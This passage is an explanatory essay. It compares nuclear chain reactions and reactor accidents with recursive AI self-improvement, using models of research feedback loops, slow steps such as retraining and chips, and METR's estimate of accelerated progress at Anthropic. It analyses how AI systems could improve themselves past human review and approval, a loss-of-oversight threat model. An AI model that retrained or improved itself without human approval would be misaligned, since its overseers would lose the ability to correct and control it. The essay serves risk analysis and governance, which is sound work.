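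Pesce's remedy is insurance. Parliaments take years to amend a law and courts act after the damage, but an insurer can change a premium as soon as its estimate of a risk changes. From the 1760s, surveyors for Lloyd's Register graded the soundness of ships. Owners of badly graded ships faced ruinous premiums and got no cargo, so a private register was in effect regulating shipping generations before governments did. Pesce proposes "pan-insurance", a system of cover for all work done by AI, from the makers of models to individual users. The cover has to be connected because a flaw in one popular model could cause losses at thousands of firms on the same day. Insurers would ask how many months pass between generations of a system and how many people must approve before it can change itself. They would refuse to cover a system that retrains continuously with no human approval, which Pesce calls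 a "prompt-critical configuration".

Pesce acknowledges that his insurance proposal could fail. Before 2008 a single company, AIG, sold banks across the Western world protection against mortgage losses, and the US government had to commit $182 billion to prevent its collapse. Pesce therefore wants many insurers with independent models of the risk. The state would cover losses too large for any market, as the US Congress arranged in 1957 for nuclear accidents. Armies and governments insure themselves, so premiums would not affect them. Actuaries also have almost no record of AI systems failing together. This last problem seems the most serious, because repricing a risk every day is of little use if each price is a guess. An AI company that expected to win an enormous market by skipping a review might also pay the higher premium, or go without cover unless the law required it.

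### When a delay sets the pace

Pesce recognises that delayed neutrons make a reactor controllable only while the prompt neutrons cannot sustain the reaction by themselves. His definition for AI, however, depends on whether any delays remain, not on whether the fast steps can sustain progress by themselves. A system that retrains continuously without approval might gain so little from each round that it stalls. If a system could keep improving without a new model, it might run away between approvals even if every new model needed three signatures.

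It therefore matters whether improvements can bypass a slow step. A chain reaction has a fast route through prompt neutrons and a slow one through delayed neutrons. AI development also has faster and slower routes, since programmers can keep improving the software while they wait for new chips, but some slow steps are ones that every improvement must go through.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord suggests an equation that suits a gate. The rate of progress today depends on what the AI could do one delay ago, because anything found since then is not yet in use. In the simplest case,

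dA/dt = c × A(t − T)

where A is the AI's ability, T is the length of the delay and c sets the speed of everything else in the loop. The table shows how long A takes to double with no delay, with a three-month delay for every improvement, and with a three-month delay that one improvement in ten manages to skip.

| No delay | All improvements wait | One in ten skips the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.4 months | 2.2 months |
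| 3 days | 4 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 7 hours | 16 days | 3 days |

The rest of the loop becomes 100 times faster from the top row to the bottom. If every improvement has to wait for the slow step, growth speeds up less than fivefold, so the step restrains even a very strong loop. A reactor has no equivalent of a step that nothing can bypass. If one improvement in ten gets through early, growth speeds up 22-fold. These early improvements hardly affect growth in the top row but determine its speed in the bottom row. A company could therefore rely on a slow step for years and find that it no longer restrains anything once the fast part of the work has become powerful enough.

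### Which steps are slow today

The durations below come from work that Forethought and Pesce published in 2025 and 2026.

| Step | Typical duration | Can progress get round it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning or re-equipping a finished model | Days to months | Not needed, as this is the fast route |
| Training a new model | About 3 months | Partly, by improving finished models |
| Making a stock of new chips | Many months | Yes, through better software |
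| Building a chip factory | 3 to 4 years | Yes, through better software and chip designs |
| Human choice of goals and review | Varies | Only if people allow it |

Epoch AI found that the time spent training the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects training runs to stop lengthening at around nine months, probably in about 2027, because a longer run would no longer be worth the wait.

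Researchers test ideas in smaller runs before a large one, and these experiments also need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times experimental computing to the power 0.45. Ten times as much labour alone then makes progress only about 3.5 times as fast, while ten times as much of both makes it ten times as fast. A shortage of chips for experiments reduces what each round of research yields without necessarily making the round longer, so it is more like a neutron absorber than a delayed neutron.

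People still choose the goals and judge the results, and this has become a slow step because the work around it has sped up. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, most of it written by Claude, and human review of that code had become a bottleneck. The company cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit how much faster the whole can go. Suppose a round of research takes 100 days, including 20 for human decisions and review. If AI does the other 80 days' work ten times faster, the round takes 28 days. If AI does that work instantly, the round still takes 20 days, so it is only five times as fast as before.

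The limit lasts only while people do the work that takes those 20 days. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code, and the company calculates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version of itself* (2026), the share of model research and development that Claude leads rose from zero in February to 26 percent in August. Claude counts as leading a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction, under human supervision. An OpenAI employee quoted in Scribner's *What "RSI" means and why some fear it could trigger an AI doomsday* (2026) says the company has largely automated the training of experimental models, though people still direct the experiments.

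Choosing a research direction seems harder to hand over to AI than coding or review. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had led a session astray and had its models suggest the next step. Another model, given the outcome of the session, rated the best model's suggestion above the human choice 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model of five months earlier. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 percent of the time. People at their best therefore still choose better than the models, though this may not last long.

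These slow steps have not prevented an acceleration so far. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate of a doubled pace of progress at Anthropic applies to well-defined tasks. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's investigators saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot easily check that judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

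### The three loops and the counterpart of prompt critical

Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, who distinguished the three feedback loops for Forethought, give each loop a different lag. In the software loop, the main lag is training a new model, which takes about three months. In the chip technology loop, manufacturers need many months to fit new techniques into their factories and print enough chips to matter. In the chip production loop, building new factories takes years. The lags also vary within each loop. A factory can often start printing a new chip design immediately, but an improved chip-printing machine takes time to build and install.

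Software progress does not have to wait for the two slower loops, so new chips are the closest thing in AI to delayed neutrons. The growth equation makes the likeness fairly precise. Suppose AI does all the software research and r, the returns to software research, is 0.75. If the stock of chips doubles, AI research labour doubles. That extra labour eventually yields 0.75 of a doubling in software efficiency, which adds to the labour and yields a further 0.56 of a doubling, and so on. One doubling of chips therefore leads to

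1 + 0.75 + 0.56 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4

doublings of AI labour. The same sum gives the length of the chain of prompt fissions that follows a single delayed neutron. In both cases the fast process multiplies what the slow process supplies and then runs down.

At an r of 0.9, each doubling of chips leads to ten doublings of labour, and at 0.99 it leads to 100. At 1, the series no longer has a finite sum, and software progress can keep up its pace without new chips. On this reading, the counterpart of a prompt critical reactor is a software-only intelligence explosion, driven by better algorithms while the stock of chips stays fixed. This comparison is an interpretation, as Pesce uses "prompt critical" for something else and Forethought's account of the three loops does not mention reactors.

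Forethought puts the odds of acceleration at about 90 percent for the three loops together and about 50 percent for software alone. Under this interpretation, the difference leaves roughly a 40 percent chance that AI progress would fall within its own version of the control margin, where it would accelerate but only at the pace of chips and factories.

The margin between critical and prompt critical could be much wider for AI than for a reactor. If the returns are 0.75 for software and 0.5 for chips, 40 percent of the total return comes through chips, the slow route, whereas only 0.65 percent of the neutrons from uranium-235 fission are delayed. With those proportions, the combined returns could rise from 1 to about 1.67 before software could accelerate alone. Progress could still be fast within that margin. If the software return, r, were 0.9 and the stock of chips doubled once a year, AI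 labour would eventually double about every five weeks without passing the counterpart of prompt critical. A reactor operator can keep the reaction slow by staying near the bottom of the margin, but AI progress might become too fast for most institutions well before it reached the top.

Forethought describes three scenarios that fit this scheme. In the "gradual" one, software and chip technology are not enough to accelerate progress, so the acceleration has to wait for factories and starts with progress at about its 2020 to 2024 pace. In the "bumpy" one, software progress accelerates on its own but slows after roughly a thousandfold improvement, and the slower loops then drive further progress. This resembles a prompt surge that ends before it destroys the reactor. In the "rapid" one, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI then shortens the lags in the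 other loops, so chips and factories never slow progress down.

### Would retraining hold back software?

The software loop also has a slow step, because most of the largest gains require a new model, which companies train from scratch. If every improvement had to wait three months for training, software progress might not run away even with an r above 1.

Davidson examined this objection in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which he presents as a rough research note. Leaving retraining aside, he estimates that software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, with a plausible range from two to more than ten. The growth equation also gives five when p is 0.6 and h is 0.4. Retraining raises the number from five to six. For the whole loop to run twice as fast, training must also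 take half as long, and a company can achieve that by using one extra doubling of efficiency to train an equally good model with half the computing.

Retraining makes surprisingly little difference. In the earlier example with a first doubling of six months, it lengthens the time the equation takes to reach infinity from about 46 months to about 55, matching Davidson's estimate of a delay of around 20 percent. Retraining matters more in extreme cases. If the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of software, with retraining it takes two, and the time to infinity goes from 12 months to more than 20.

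Davidson also built a simple simulation in which software efficiency doubles about once a month at the start, ten times as fast as in early 2025. The simulated company uses half its computing to look for better algorithms and half to keep retraining its AI. The table gives the time from full automation of the research until software efficiency in the simulation reaches infinity.

| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run took 30 days | First training run took 100 days |
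|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

In the simulation, retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long, compared with 20 percent longer in the simpler calculation. The results differ because the simulation has AI take over the research while training runs are still long. The simpler calculation assumes that progress has been speeding up for some time and that companies have already shortened their runs, so retraining adds less delay. Retraining would therefore slow a sudden takeover of research more than a gradual one, which would be useful because people would have had less time to prepare for a sudden one.

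Forethought concludes that retraining would slow a software explosion but not block it, and that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely if training still takes about three months when it begins. Davidson assumes that companies can always halve the length of a training run by spreading the work over more chips. If they cannot, retraining could slow the explosion much more, and any fixed minimum length for a run would rule out infinite progress in a finite time, as Ord showed. But Davidson also leaves out improvements to finished models, such as better tools or ways to run them more cheaply. These take effect without retraining, like the one improvement in ten in the earlier table, and if they are large enough, an explosion could be much faster.

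### Delays that shrink, and improvements that pile up

In a reactor, the delayed neutron fraction, β, depends on which nuclei split and how their fragments decay. Operators cannot lower it by working faster, and a growing reaction does not shorten the half-life of fragments such as bromine-87. By contrast, AI and the companies that build it can both change the delays in AI development.

Training is a slow step that would get shorter as progress sped up. Suppose a company wants the best possible model by a certain date, and each training run is limited to the chips and algorithms available when it starts. A longer run does more computing but has to start earlier, with worse chips and algorithms. If the two together improve at a continuous rate g, the best length for a run is 1/g. Epoch AI puts progress at about threefold a year for algorithms and 1.35-fold a year for chip performance per dollar.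 That makes g about 1.4 a year and the best run 8.6 months long, which is Epoch AI's own central estimate. If algorithms improved as fast as in Davidson's simulation, doubling every month, the best run would last only about six weeks. Companies would then shorten their runs for ordinary commercial reasons, at the time when outsiders most needed the delay.

Forethought expects AI to shorten the longer delays too, by inventing faster ways to build factories and print chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill point out that a population of fruit flies, brains included, can double in days, so physics doesn't require years to make more computing machinery. They acknowledge that this doesn't show anyone could build general-purpose chips that fast. For the next few years, the time it takes to build a chip factory will probably be much harder to cut than the wait for a required signature, since a manager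 can drop that requirement in an afternoon. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports that people are still involved in designing AI but that design cycles are getting shorter.

Some delays could grow as AI improves. Today companies improve their training data partly by paying human experts to demonstrate tasks. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that this source will run out once AI is better than the experts, after which AI will have to produce better data than any that exists. Forethought expects this to slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it, since training by trial and error can already produce data that is better than human data.

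Slow steps in AI also differ from delayed neutrons in how their results arrive. Fission fragments decay at random times, so a reactor receives delayed neutrons steadily, whereas a training run delivers its results when it ends. Improvements that researchers find during a run take effect together in the next one. If software efficiency doubles every six months and a new model appears every six months, each model is twice as efficient as the last. If AI makes the research ten times as fast and the gap between models stays the same, ten doublings accumulate between releases and the next model is about 1,000 times as efficient. The delay slows the feedback, but it also means that no models are released at the efficiency levels in between.

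In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord counts larger jumps between models among the dangers of self-improvement, because society would lose the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful models. With monthly releases and the same pace of research, each model would be only about three times as efficient as the one before. The smaller steps could help people see trouble coming, but each improvement would also start contributing to further research up to five months sooner.

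## What ends a chain reaction, and what might slow AI progress

The growth law for a chain reaction treats k as a constant, but a strong reaction changes k by heating, boiling or breaking the material around it. In most reactors k falls, which ends the surge, though in a few designs it can rise and make the surge worse.

### How a reaction changes its own k

Reactor fuel is mostly uranium-238, which rarely splits. It absorbs more neutrons when it is hot, because its atoms vibrate more and can capture neutrons over a wider range of speeds. Heating the fuel therefore lowers k, an effect engineers call temperature feedback. In most reactors, water slows the neutrons, which makes them more likely to cause fission, so k falls when the water boils and steam replaces it. This effect of steam bubbles, or voids, is called void feedback.

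The chain reaction in a bomb stops because the explosion blows the core apart. As the core expands, its nuclei move further apart and more neutrons escape. The critical mass varies with the inverse square of the density, so when the core's radius grows by 10 percent, the critical mass rises by 77 percent. If every fission causes two more, each generation releases about as much energy as all the earlier ones together, so the metal hardly moves until the last few generations. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of uranium, of which less than one kilogram, a little over 1 percent, had fissioned when the reaction ended.

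### TRIGA, SL-1 and Chernobyl

TRIGA research reactors, which many universities run, can go past prompt critical for a fraction of a second without harm. *Transient Behavior of TRIGA, a Zirconium-Hydride, Water-Moderated Reactor* (Stone, Sleeper and colleagues, 1959) describes tests in which sudden increases in k of up to 1.6 percent, more than twice the control margin, sent the power as high as 250 megawatts. The water around the fuel did not detectably boil. TRIGA fuel mixes uranium with zirconium hydride, whose hydrogen slows the neutrons. When the fuel heats up, the hydrogen atoms vibrate faster and give energy back to the neutrons, so fewer neutrons cause fission. Because the hydrogen is in the same rods as the uranium, k falls almost as soon as the power rises.

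Jožef Stefan Institute's *Reactor Physics Pulsing* (2026) sets out the sequence, and a simple model shows why the pulse ends. Let x be how far the reactor starts above prompt critical, E the energy released so far, and a the amount by which each unit of energy lowers k. The reaction grows at the rate (x − a × E) / T. Adding up that growth from almost no power gives

power = E × (x − a × E / 2) / T

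The power peaks when a × E equals x, which is when heat has brought k back down to prompt critical. As the IAEA describes, the fuel keeps heating after the peak, so k keeps falling and the power drops to a low level. By then k is as far below prompt critical as it started above it. In the largest of the 1959 pulses, k would have fallen from 1.016 to about 0.998 without anyone moving a rod.

This protection has a limit. In the model, doubling x doubles the pulse's energy and quadruples its peak power. A safety analysis in the files of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, uses the same model to calculate how large a jump in k a TRIGA can take before its fuel exceeds 1,100 °C.

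SL-1, a US Army prototype in Idaho for powering remote radar stations, also had feedback that lowered k, but it acted too late. In January 1961 a night crew was reassembling the reactor after maintenance. According to Idaho National Laboratory, one of the men lifted the central control rod by hand to reconnect it to its drive. The rod had a history of sticking. Atomic Insights' *What Caused the SL-1 Accident?* puts the critical point at 16 to 17 inches of withdrawal and prompt critical at 20, so the whole control margin was three or four inches of rod travel.

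What is Nuclear's *The SL-1 disaster* reports that the power then grew by a factor of e every four milliseconds until it peaked at about 20 gigawatts. At that rate, power takes about a tenth of a second to climb from one watt to the peak. The peak was more than 6,000 times the reactor's rated power, according to Atomic Insights' *Accident Consequences*, and the surge ended partly because steam formed in the core. The burst released 130 million joules, about as much energy as 31 kilograms of TNT. The same steam also drove a seven-foot column of water upwards, and all three men died.

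The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 was an RBMK, a Soviet design that uses graphite to slow the neutrons and water to carry off the heat. The water also absorbs some neutrons, so k rises when it boils. If all the water in the core had turned to steam, k would have risen by four to five times the control margin. The World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors* lists this positive void feedback and the design of the control rods as unsafe features, which engineers later changed.

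That night the operators were running the reactor at about 200 megawatts, a sixteenth of its rated heat output, for a test. According to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International, they had withdrawn most of the absorbers to keep it going, and the water in its channels was close to boiling. A small change in temperature or pressure could now make steam and raise k quickly, and the missing absorbers made the effect stronger. When the operators pressed the emergency button, the rods at first raised k at the bottom of the core, because each had a graphite section that pushed water out as it moved down. The rods needed about 18 seconds to go all the way in, but within a few seconds the power had passed ten times its rated level.

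In the equation for the TRIGA pulse, feedback of this kind makes the coefficient *a* negative. The power then never falls, and eventually it rises in proportion to the square of the energy already released. The equation for AI software also produces this singular growth whenever *r*, the returns to software research, is above 1.

Safety therefore depends on the direction of the feedback as well as the width of the margin. Feedback brought the TRIGA back under control after it had gone far beyond its margin. The Chernobyl reactor started inside its margin, and its own steam helped push it past the limit. SL-1 shows that feedback in the right direction must also act soon enough to prevent damage. The direction can also change with operating conditions. At full power, hot fuel in an RBMK lowered k by more than the steam raised it, so years of normal running gave operators little warning of how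 the reactor would behave at low power.

### What could slow the AI loop

In AI, the counterpart of hot fuel is anything that makes each improvement harder to get than the last. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists several such frictions. The best-documented is that ideas get harder to find. In computer hardware, farming and drug development, the same rate of progress has required more and more researchers.

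Some improvements also have low ceilings. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the low-level programs that run a model's calculations on its chips. If these programs already use half of the chips' capacity, they can become at most twice as efficient. Similarly, suppose training a model uses half its computing on each of two processes, and AI is good at improving only one. However efficient that process becomes, the computing needed for training can fall by at most half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the part that AI cannot improve holds it back.

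Many tasks also lack a clear right answer. AI has advanced fastest where a computer can check the result, as it can when optimising an algorithm but not when deciding which problem deserves a year of effort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI is more likely to accelerate soon in a narrow set of abilities than in everything that matters to the economy. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects people to hand over whatever they can specify as a task and keep the essential work in between, which is hard to formalise. He points to software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but ship products only moderately faster. The work people keep would slow the loop for as long as it stays hard to formalise. Narayanan also welcomes this, because it gives people points at which to keep control.

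Finally, testing ideas takes chips, and the supply of working chips depends on factories, power and local consent to data centres. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, a rate that can't continue indefinitely.

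### Can research labour replace chips?

A software-only intelligence explosion would multiply research labour while the number of chips stayed the same. Whether that could work depends on how well labour can substitute for experiments. More careful researchers might choose better experiments and learn more from small ones, but perhaps every good idea eventually needs a test that uses a lot of compute.

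Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to chips, companies that minimise their costs will use σ percent more chips per researcher. Labour and chips are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The table shows how much research effort would grow if labour grew and chips did not, assuming the two start out equally important.

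| σ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no gain | no gain |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 2.58 | 35 times | 3,200 times |

If σ is below 1, research effort soon reaches a ceiling that adding AI researchers cannot raise. Software progress could then accelerate without limit only if each discovery made the next one easier (h below zero). Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider this implausible because even a fixed team of people could then set off an intelligence explosion.

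They tried to estimate σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They collected staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and the amount of computing used for training for each company and year, 27 cases in all. They then looked at how the number of chips per researcher changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. This gave a σ of 2.58, which means labour is a good substitute for computing.

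A second version of the calculation gave the opposite answer. It assumes that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the leading models, rather than computing in general. Those models grew so fast that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing. The resulting estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. On that estimate, adding researchers without also running more of these large experiments would achieve nothing.

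Neither figure is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no data on how much computing each company used for research, so they assumed that it was always a third of what the company used for training. This assumption means that every company in the data could run the same number of full-size experiments every year, yet the second version is meant to estimate how companies adjust that number. They acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong". The assumed share is doubtful too, since Epoch AI later estimated that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and training computing in 2024 went to experiments. The first version's result depends on how chip prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold of 1.

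A value of σ near 1 would also make a software-only explosion less likely. If σ were exactly 1 and labour and chips counted equally, r would have to exceed 2, rather than 1, for software progress to accelerate on its own. Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research, all below that threshold.

No later study seems to have settled the matter. Cunningham and colleagues call the 2025 results inconclusive and suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing. Tadepalli ran a newer simulation of the loop in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) and found an explosion in 49 percent of runs. But Tadepalli explicitly leaves out shortages of chips for experiments and training, so the 49 percent is an estimate of how likely an explosion would be without those shortages.

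### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Ramez Naam, who disputed the time-horizon trend, had already questioned whether AI could speed up its own development enough to cause a runaway. In September, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he wrote that this feedback loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away". The economist Noah Smith, on whose site the article appeared, summarises Naam's evidence in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). On Smith's account, OpenAI's internal data suggest that AI can automate only short pieces of research. Each gain in ability should speed up research by less than the last, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more chips and money. Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating. He still expects AI to advance very fast by the standards of almost any other technology,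 and he concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

Naam refers to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, but their own rough calculation is less pessimistic. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Historically, each extra point has required about 15 percent more algorithmic efficiency or computing power. They also estimate that 15 percent more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 15 percent more efficient. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15 percent more productive.

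Between February 2025 and mid-2026, Anthropic's models gained 16 points, and by the end its engineers reported that the models made them four times as productive. Spread evenly, that is a productivity gain of about 9 percent per point, or 60 percent of what the loop needs. On this calculation the loop has to become about 1.7 times stronger, rather than the five to ten times Naam estimates. But the fourfold figure is probably too high. With the other numbers unchanged, Naam's estimate would mean that engineers became roughly 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over the same period, which is not absurd.

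The effect per point may also have changed recently, which the average would not show. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be 17 percent per point, above the threshold. If the last eight had doubled productivity, the recent figure would be 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point is rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

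Naam's claim that progress was not accelerating has held up worst. METR's investigation of Anthropic, published in November, found that progress had sped up, and not because training compute was growing faster. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Cotra (2026) concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much.

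His argument about diminishing returns is stronger. According to Smith, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also find that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of it requires more research spending than the one before. Progress can still accelerate while budgets grow quickly. The acceleration would fade when budgets stopped growing, unless the loop had by then become strong enough to sustain it without budget growth.

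### Why the gain could rise

AI research can improve the researchers themselves, whereas the last neutron in a chain reaction is no better at splitting uranium than the first. A reaction can raise k only by changing its surroundings, as happened when steam formed in the reactor at Chernobyl. A better AI model might choose better experiments, do tasks that its predecessor could not, or see a connection that a million weaker copies would miss. This is the strongest reason to think that AI's feedback could be positive, and that estimates based on past data may be too low.

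The number of AI researchers could be large even without better judgement. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. In one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens to do what would take a person a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could match the daily work of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be about ten times higher or lower. This assumes that AI as good as expert researchers would cost no more to run than today's models.

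From their estimates of r, Chan and colleagues calculate that fully automated research could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if there were no bottlenecks. That time also depends on p. Their estimates average 1.40 for p and 1.01 for h. A p above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress, which is hard to believe when people or models duplicate some of each other's work. If p were 0.6 and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years.

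There are several replies to the argument about chips. Researchers already extrapolate from very small experiments to large models, and AI might learn to do so more accurately. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, the same chips can run a thousand tests instead of one. More efficient software could also reduce the compute some experiments need, and some advances need no experiments. But Whitfill and Wu point out that if labour and large experiments are complements, a fixed reduction in the compute needed per experiment raises the limit set by chips only once and does not change the outcome. AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating to keep raising that limit.

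There may be a limit to how much anyone can learn from small experiments. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) discusses algorithms whose benefits appear only at large scale, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. An automated researcher with a small budget for experiments might have tested the transformer, seen little benefit and abandoned it.

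The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel compares AI research to mathematics, where AI went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. Like mathematics, AI research has results that a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The comparison is weaker when it comes to computing power, because testing a way to train a large model can take far more of it than checking a proof.

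A critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work lies in turning vague goals into measures that a model cannot cheat. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that general progress shows up on many measures at once, such as how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. Researchers designed the transformer to improve translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images too. Patel also paid for a study of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. The data had improved mainly through filtering and artificial text, which machine-learning researchers can produce without expertise in other subjects. That partly answers Wu, since AI could take over such work. But it doesn't address subjects such as biology, where Chan and colleagues expect progress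 to depend more on slow and expensive real-world tests.

### A limit need not be a low one

Sceptics are right that every runaway process reaches a limit, which they sometimes give as a reason why AI progress cannot run away. Ord's account of an intelligence explosion ends in a plateau, and Chan and colleagues agree that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches the limits of computation and physics.

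In Yudkowsky and Soares's If Anyone Builds It, a character called Simplicio thinks it is safe to keep stacking uranium because the reaction must stop somewhere. Another character replies that a supernova is dangerous even though it cannot get infinitely hot: "Just because there's a limit somewhere doesn't mean the limit is low." Real chain reactions support this. The TRIGA pulse ended before the water boiled, the SL-1 reaction ended after wrecking the reactor, and the Hiroshima bomb reached its limit with almost 99 percent of its uranium unused.

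The reply defeats the argument from limits but gives no reason to think the limit is high. Forethought's researchers discuss an estimate of how far AI could surpass the human brain in efficiency. It extrapolates a known relation between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from, and arrives at an ideal brain the size of a honeybee's that has learned for a million years. James Tillman of Forethought doubts the estimate, with good reason, since it extends the relation far beyond anything people have tested.

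The height of the limit matters more or less depending on how fast progress accelerates before reaching it. The next table uses the estimates from Chan and colleagues, with software efficiency doubling in the first four and a half months, and assumes that nothing slows progress before the limit.

| Limit on software efficiency | Time to reach it, p = 1.4 | Time to reach it, p = 0.6 and the same r |
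|---|---|---|
| 32 times today's | 14 months | 18 months |
| 1,000 times | 18 months | 28 months |
| 1 million times | 19 months | 37 months |

In the faster case, going from a thousandfold to a millionfold takes about five weeks, so people who had hoped for a low limit would have little time to learn they were wrong. Returns would probably shrink before the limit was reached, making the last steps take longer.

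When heat stops a reactor pulse, the power falls back almost to nothing. AI that ran out of possible improvements would instead stay at the highest capability it had reached, and people would still have to live with it.

Surveys and experiments could help show where the limit lies. Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, and with both. If extra researchers hardly helped, the limit set by today's chips would be close. Companies could also test new algorithms on models of several sizes. According to research that Cunningham and colleagues cite, progress in the first stage of training has made small models about 1.5 times as efficient each year and the largest models about 2.5 times. If that gap reflects how algorithms work, software progress would soon stall without more chips. But the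 gap might exist only because companies were building ever larger models and looked for methods to suit them. A company could find out by having its AI researchers work for several months on models of a fixed size. If they kept finding large improvements, a shortage of chips would be much less likely to stop the loop.

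## Predicting the threshold: what Fermi could measure and what AI researchers can

Fermi's team could predict which layer of bricks would make the Chicago pile critical. They had one quantity to count, a theory they had tested in smaller piles, and a way of plotting the counts that turned a steep curve into a nearly straight line.

Turned upside down, the formula for subcritical multiplication, N = S / (1 − k), becomes

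S / N = 1 − k

The reciprocal of the count therefore measures how far the pile is from critical, and it falls to zero as k reaches 1. Fermi also corrected for the pile's growing size, but the principle is the same.

Nobody would have known to plot the reciprocal of the count without the theory. The count rose from 4,400 a minute at 51 layers to 12,400 at 54, a factor of 2.8. The pile had no steady count at layer 57, but an observer who expected another factor of 2.8 for every three layers would have forecast about 35,000 there and 99,000 at layer 60, with no threshold in between. That forecast and a straight line through the reciprocals both fit the last two counts, and Fermi could choose between them only because he knew how neutrons multiply.

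AI researchers can count test scores, but these are a poorer measure than Fermi's neutron counts. Yudkowsky noted in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* that discoveries are hard to measure in a common unit. The growth equation is a theory of sorts, but estimates of r, the returns to software research, fall on both sides of the threshold. The link in the loop that most resembles k is the extent to which more capable models speed up algorithmic progress. Two METR researchers who helped build a model of the loop wrote in a July note, METR (2026), that this link is its most uncertain.

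Forecasters have also done worse than Fermi, who could show on the chart where the trace would level off. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In November, METR estimated a speed-up of about two times at one leading company.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

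METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

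The data covered models that the public has never seen. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR learned when each of these models became available to most Anthropic employees, so it could place them on the same timeline as the released models. A model can speed up research inside a company for months before outsiders hear of it. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

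The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95 percent interval, 1.5 to 2.8, accounts for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. Varying the assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gives a wider range of 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these variants fit the data about equally well.

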